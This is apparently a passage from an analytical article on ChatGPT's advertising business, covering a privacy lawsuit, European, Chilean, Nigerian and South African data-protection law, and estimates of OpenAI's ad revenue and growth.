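In her amended complaint, Couture cites OpenAI's marketing to argue that the company encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise keep for a doctor or close friend. Drecksler (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* that she cites a January publication in which OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day. OpenAI replies that its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions.

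If the case goes ahead, much will depend on what the code sent. p4sc4l distinguishes the content of prompts, or data that reveals it, from generic analytics information. A page title could fall between them, because analytics code commonly records titles and ChatGPT names chats after their subjects. A title such as "Managing credit card debt" could reveal a topic without including any of the user's own words. People can use their browser's developer tools to see which companies ChatGPT.com contacts today, but that won't show what it sent in 2025.

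Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

### What European law asks of the ads

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads, so users have to agree first and can withdraw later. For what it calls generic ads, and for measuring results, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests. That basis doesn't require users to agree, but the company must need the data for a genuine purpose, and users' interests and rights must not outweigh that purpose.

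OpenAI had little choice about the first of these. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority that Facebook could not justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest without users' consent.

An ad chosen from a private conversation is less clearly generic. OpenAI could argue that the system doesn't consult a profile, so the ad is like one for boots beside a magazine article about hiking. But every reader of the magazine sees the same article, whereas the woman in Santiago wrote her half of the conversation herself. A single chat can contain more about a person than months of browsing history. A regulator that considered this difference important could ask OpenAI to get consent for generic ads too.

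The same problem is harder with health data, because Article 9 of the GDPR usually requires a company to get explicit consent to use it. OpenAI keeps ads away from health conversations, but its system has to analyse a conversation to tell whether it is about health. OpenAI could argue that this check protects users and should not count as advertising. A critic could reply that OpenAI needs the check only because it is looking for somewhere to put an ad.

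People in the EU also have an absolute right under Article 21 to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. If generic ads count as direct marketing, OpenAI must stop using a person's data for them when that person objects. The ad-free version would do this, but its lower message limits could look like a penalty for using a legal right.

In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires such services to publish a searchable archive of their ads, including who paid for each one, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The requirement takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around the end of December 2026. If OpenAI includes every version that creative enhancements produce, European advertisers could then read the headlines generated for their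 ads.

### Chile, Nigeria and South Africa

The three countries' data-protection laws have much in common with the GDPR but may be harder to enforce. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the data of users who live in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI OpCo in San Francisco is responsible for the data of users who live anywhere else.

Chile's Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI added the country. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or track their behaviour. Consent must be specific and given through a clear action, so a setting that was already switched on wouldn't count. OpenAI could instead claim a legitimate interest in personalised ads, but Chileans can object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. The law also creates Chile's first dedicated data-protection agency,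 which will need time to carry out investigations.

**Nigeria.** The Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria. It lets them rely on either consent or legitimate interests, but silence doesn't count as consent, and people have the right to object to direct marketing. In February 2025 Nigeria's regulator fined Meta $32.8 million over practices that included behavioural advertising without users' express consent, and the two sides later settled. That case involved ads based on profiles, so it is a closer precedent for ChatGPT's personalised ads than for those based on a single chat.

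Section 69 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act generally requires consent before a company sends marketing by email, text message or similar electronic communication to someone who isn't a customer. For other direct marketing, section 11 gives people the right to object. An ad below a chatbot's answer doesn't clearly fall under either rule, because it arrives electronically but as part of a page the user has opened, not as a message in an inbox. OpenAI needs permission before it shows the ad if section 69 applies, and needs to offer a way to refuse if section 11 does.

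For someone in these countries who objects to all direct marketing, turning personalization off may not be enough. As in Europe, that depends on how regulators classify ads based on a single chat.

The Peruvian shoe retailer sells to people in Chile, so the new Chilean law probably applies to it even though it has no office there. PPC Land points out that the advertiser, not OpenAI, is responsible for having a legal basis to send customers' hashed details through the pixel. The pixel treats consent as given by default, which fits poorly with a law that requires a clear action. The retailer should ask Chilean visitors for consent before the pixel runs, pass on any refusal, and turn off automatic advanced matching if it can't do both.

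## Estimating what the expansion is worth to OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't publish its ad revenue by country, so outsiders have to estimate what the 26 countries it added in October are worth. The best starting point is the $1 billion annualized run rate it announced on 31 August.

### Why $1 billion is not a year's revenue

AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* explains that a run rate is what a company would make in a year if it kept earning at its current pace. A $1 billion run rate meant OpenAI was earning about $2.7 million a day from ads. It had not yet earned $1 billion from them in total, because the ads were less than seven months old and had brought in far less at first.

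Revenue already collected is easy to confuse with an annualized pace. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a March report suggesting that OpenAI had "banked" more than $100 million in the first six weeks of its US test. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* describes the same $100 million as an annualized pace, which would bring in about $12 million in six weeks.

The choice of period also matters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, points out that a company can scale up a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that OpenAI's company-wide figure combines subscription revenue with a yearly projection of how much customers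 will use its products, but this doesn't explain how OpenAI treats ads.

The latest figure for ChatGPT ad revenue is an annualized $3 billion, which OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She said the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and jumped to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, when shops compete hardest for advertising space. If the higher rate lasted only a week, it added about $19 million in revenue. Until January figures are available, the $2 billion rate is a better guide to an ordinary month.

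### The $2.5 billion target for 2026

In April, OpenAI said it expected to make $2.5 billion from ads this year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. The table roughly estimates what OpenAI will make, based on the published run rates. It assumes that the run rate rose steadily between the published figures and, generously, that it will stay at $3 billion until New Year.

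| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | $0 to $0.1 billion | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | $238 million |
| 31 August to 26 November | $1 billion to $2 billion | $358 million |
| 26 November to 31 December | $3 billion | $288 million |
| Whole year | | $890 million |

That is a little over a third of the target. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have to earn about $1.9 billion in the last five weeks of the year, a pace of almost $20 billion a year. Uneven growth could shift the estimate by $100 million or more, but not by enough to reach the target.

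When the run rate reached $1 billion, eMarketer's headline described the 2026 target as "within closer reach". That makes more sense if the target was a run rate for the end of the year. If so, OpenAI has already passed it, at least for the Cyber Monday period. But The Daily Upside's wording suggests that OpenAI meant revenue for the year.

### Ads as a share of OpenAI's business

OpenAI's annualized revenue from all its products was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. The August figure for ads is 2% of that, but the two figures are three months apart. Ads would be 4% of the total at the $2 billion pace from just before the holidays, and 6% at the Cyber Monday pace. A full-year comparison is fairer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and $890 million would be about 2.5%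 of that.

Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $1 billion is about 83 cents per user a year, though the dates differ here too because the user count is from October. At the $2 billion pace, the average is $1.67. Many of those users aren't eligible to see ads. If half of them see ads, the $2 billion pace works out to $3.33 for each user who does.

Google's search business brought in $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* from Mobile Dev Memo, a newsletter and podcast on digital advertising. That is about $2 billion every three days. Mobile Dev Memo sees the low revenue per ChatGPT user as a sign of how much the business could grow. Low revenue could also mean that chatbot ads are worth less, as some advertisers' results suggest.

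### What 100,000 advertisers means

OpenAI's October count of 100,000 covers advertisers that have run campaigns. The Information reported it as the number that "now use the platform", up from 20,000 in late August. A count of everyone who has ever advertised can only go up, so it doesn't measure current use. For example, it would still include a bakery that spent $40 in September and never advertised again.

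The new countries can't have caused the increase, because OpenAI published the count on the day it added them. The more likely cause is that OpenAI had opened self-serve buying in many other countries since the end of August.

Revenue grew much more slowly than the number of advertisers. In August, an annual run rate of $1 billion from 20,000 advertisers meant an average of $50,000 each. In October, the run rate was probably below $2 billion, so the average for 100,000 advertisers was probably below $20,000. This could mean that small businesses had joined, or that many of the new advertisers had tried one campaign and stopped. To tell which, we would need the number of advertisers that spent money in the past 30 days and the share of September's newcomers still buying in December.

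### How often ChatGPT shows an ad

Estimates of how often ChatGPT's answers carry ads range widely. Adthena's estimate, 4.47% of US queries, is near the bottom. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports the highest rate, with ads on 77% of the responses Seer tracked in July, up from 38% about two weeks earlier.

Seer Interactive's sample consists of prompts that the agency tracks for its clients, who want to know about questions that could lead to a sale. Business software alone accounted for 21.7% of the ads. A software company can therefore use the 77% figure to judge how crowded its market is, but the figure doesn't measure how often someone who uses ChatGPT for homework and recipes sees an ad. Seer Interactive also first reported a starting rate of 7.1%, which it later corrected to 38%.

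We can check both rates against OpenAI's revenue. Suppose 250 million people could see ads last summer, and each got 25 answers a week, or 1,300 a year. If 77% of the answers had an ad, OpenAI would have shown about 250 billion ads a year, and a $1 billion run rate would work out to $4 per thousand ads. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported that the actual price was much higher, even after falling from $60 to $25 by late June.

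At a rate of 4.47%, OpenAI would have shown about 14.5 billion ads at $69 per thousand, more than it charged at launch. The true average rate was probably between 4.47% and 77%. A price of $25 per thousand would imply a rate of about 12%, or 6% if twice as many people could see ads. The numbers of people and answers are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for 77% to be typical.

### A low and a high estimate for Chile

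A country's annual ad revenue is the number of eligible users, times the ads each one sees in a year, times the price per thousand ads, divided by 1,000.

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish user numbers for Chile, so both estimates start from its 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, about 15% of the world's population. The low case applies that share to Chile's roughly 20 million people, which gives 3 million users. The high case doubles that because internet use in Chile is above the world average. Both cases then subtract half a million for teenagers and people on versions without ads.

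| Input | Low case | High case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | 2.5 million | 5.5 million | World average use, or double |
| Answers per user per year | 1,300 | 1,300 | Assumption of 25 a week |
| Answers with an ad | 4.47% | 25% | Adthena's rate for US queries; SE Ranking's for commercial queries |
| Ads per user per year | 58 | 325 | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Price per thousand ads | $8.60 | $25 | Earlier estimate from one advertiser's click price; the June price |
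| Revenue per year | $1.2 million | $45 million | |

The high case is unlikely. It counts every question as commercial and brings in about $8 per eligible user, almost five times the worldwide average of $1.67 per weekly user. Applying that average to Chile's 3 to 6 million weekly users gives revenue of $5 million to $10 million. Even that range may be too high for the first year, because an auction with few bidders keeps prices down.

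The share of answers with an ad affects the estimate most, because it differs by a factor of 5.6 between the two cases, compared with 2.9 for the price and 2.2 for the number of users. The best first step toward a better estimate would be to measure that share in Chile by asking ordinary questions in Spanish from several Free accounts.

In a poorer country, price could matter as much. A business can't pay $25 to reach a thousand people if they rarely buy anything from it. Neither price in the table comes from Chile, and OpenAI's seven test markets in June included the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan (investingLive, 2026).

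The same method gives a rough value for the whole expansion. The places listed earlier as new or probably new have about 1.2 billion people, more than half of them in Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh. If a tenth of the 1.2 billion use ChatGPT each week, that is 120 million users. They would bring in $60 million a year at the low case's 50 cents per user, or $200 million at the worldwide average. That would add 3% to 10% to a $2 billion business.

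### Do the ads pay for free access?

OpenAI says advertising "helps keep ChatGPT available" to more than a billion people a week. There is a good economic argument for this. About 95% of ChatGPT's users were paying nothing earlier this year, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing*, and subscriptions alone were not going to cover the company's costs. Mobile Dev Memo points out that ad revenue depends on what a business will pay to reach a user, rather than what the user will pay for ChatGPT. A travel company might pay to reach someone who would never spend $8 a month on a chatbot but might spend $2,000 on a holiday.

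So far, though, the ads cover only a small part of OpenAI's costs. Forlini, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Even if the $3 billion pace lasted a full year and all of it were profit, it would cover a fifteenth of that. Investors and paying customers also covered the cost of free ChatGPT for more than three years before it had ads.

The case for ads is weaker in poorer countries. An answer costs OpenAI about as much to produce for someone in Lagos as for someone in London, but businesses pay less to reach people with less to spend. In the low case for Chile, ads bring in about 0.04 cents per answer. If an answer cost 0.1 cents (an invented figure), ad revenue would cover less than 40% of that cost.

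Mobile Dev Memo argues that advertising to free users can be profitable even if most of them are worth little to advertisers, because the ad system can learn to find the few valuable customers and bid less for everyone else. This is convincing for a country like the United States, where many well-off people use the Free plan, but less so where low incomes limit what most people can spend.

But OpenAI was already giving free answers to people in Chile and Nigeria before October. The ads leave it better off if they bring in more than they cost to run, including support, ad reviews, legal work and any payments to resellers. Even $1.2 million a year might be enough. The cost of the answers matters if OpenAI uses the ads to justify attracting more free users or raising their message limits, because it would then be paying for answers it wouldn't otherwise have produced. OpenAI doesn't appear to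 have said how much free use the ads have added.

### Forecasts to 2030

OpenAI aims to make $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade. Its advertising chief, David Dugan, gave the figure at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, according to investingLive's account of a Semafor report. That is roughly half of what Meta now makes from ads.

Digiday calculated that reaching $100 billion by 2030 from a base of $1 billion would require growth of about 216% a year, with $3.16 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028 and $31.6 billion in 2029. Friar's $3 billion is a holiday pace rather than a full year's revenue, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI is a year ahead of that path. With today's 1.2 billion users, $100 billion a year would be $83 per user, about 50 times the current average. More users would help, but most of the growth would have to come from more ads or higher prices.

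Outside forecasts are lower. In January, before the ads began, the analyst Mark Mahaney thought ad revenue of several billion dollars in 2026 and more than $25 billion by 2030 "seems reasonable", according to Briefly's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*. His 2026 figure now looks too high. In April, Mobile Dev Memo estimated that showing ads to all free users worldwide could bring in just over $1 billion a year. That was too low, because OpenAI reached that pace by August without showing ads in every country.

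eMarketer expects AI search to grow from 0.7% of US search advertising revenue to 13.6% in 2029, Axios reported in May. That forecast also includes Google and Microsoft, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI would get.

### Ads and the planned share offering

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Forlini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) connects the August announcement to pressure on the company to justify its $852 billion valuation before then. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, asks what the ad business would have to achieve to support such a valuation.

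An ad business earning $2 billion a year can't support much of that valuation by itself. Its value to investors is in its growth, which OpenAI needs because its total run rate hardly changed between late September and late November. That total was about 20% below the company's expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The ad run rate doubled between the end of August and late November, and OpenAI told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly", but the added $1 billion is only about 2% of a total of about $50 billion.

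In early December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. Expanding to new countries may not be the quickest way to raise that revenue. If OpenAI showed 10% more ads everywhere and neither prices nor usage fell, it would earn about $200 million more a year, as much as the higher estimate for the October expansion. That gives it a reason to show existing users more ads before its IPO.

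To sell shares in the United States, OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts. If those accounts show advertising revenue by region, investors can replace most of these estimates with actual figures.
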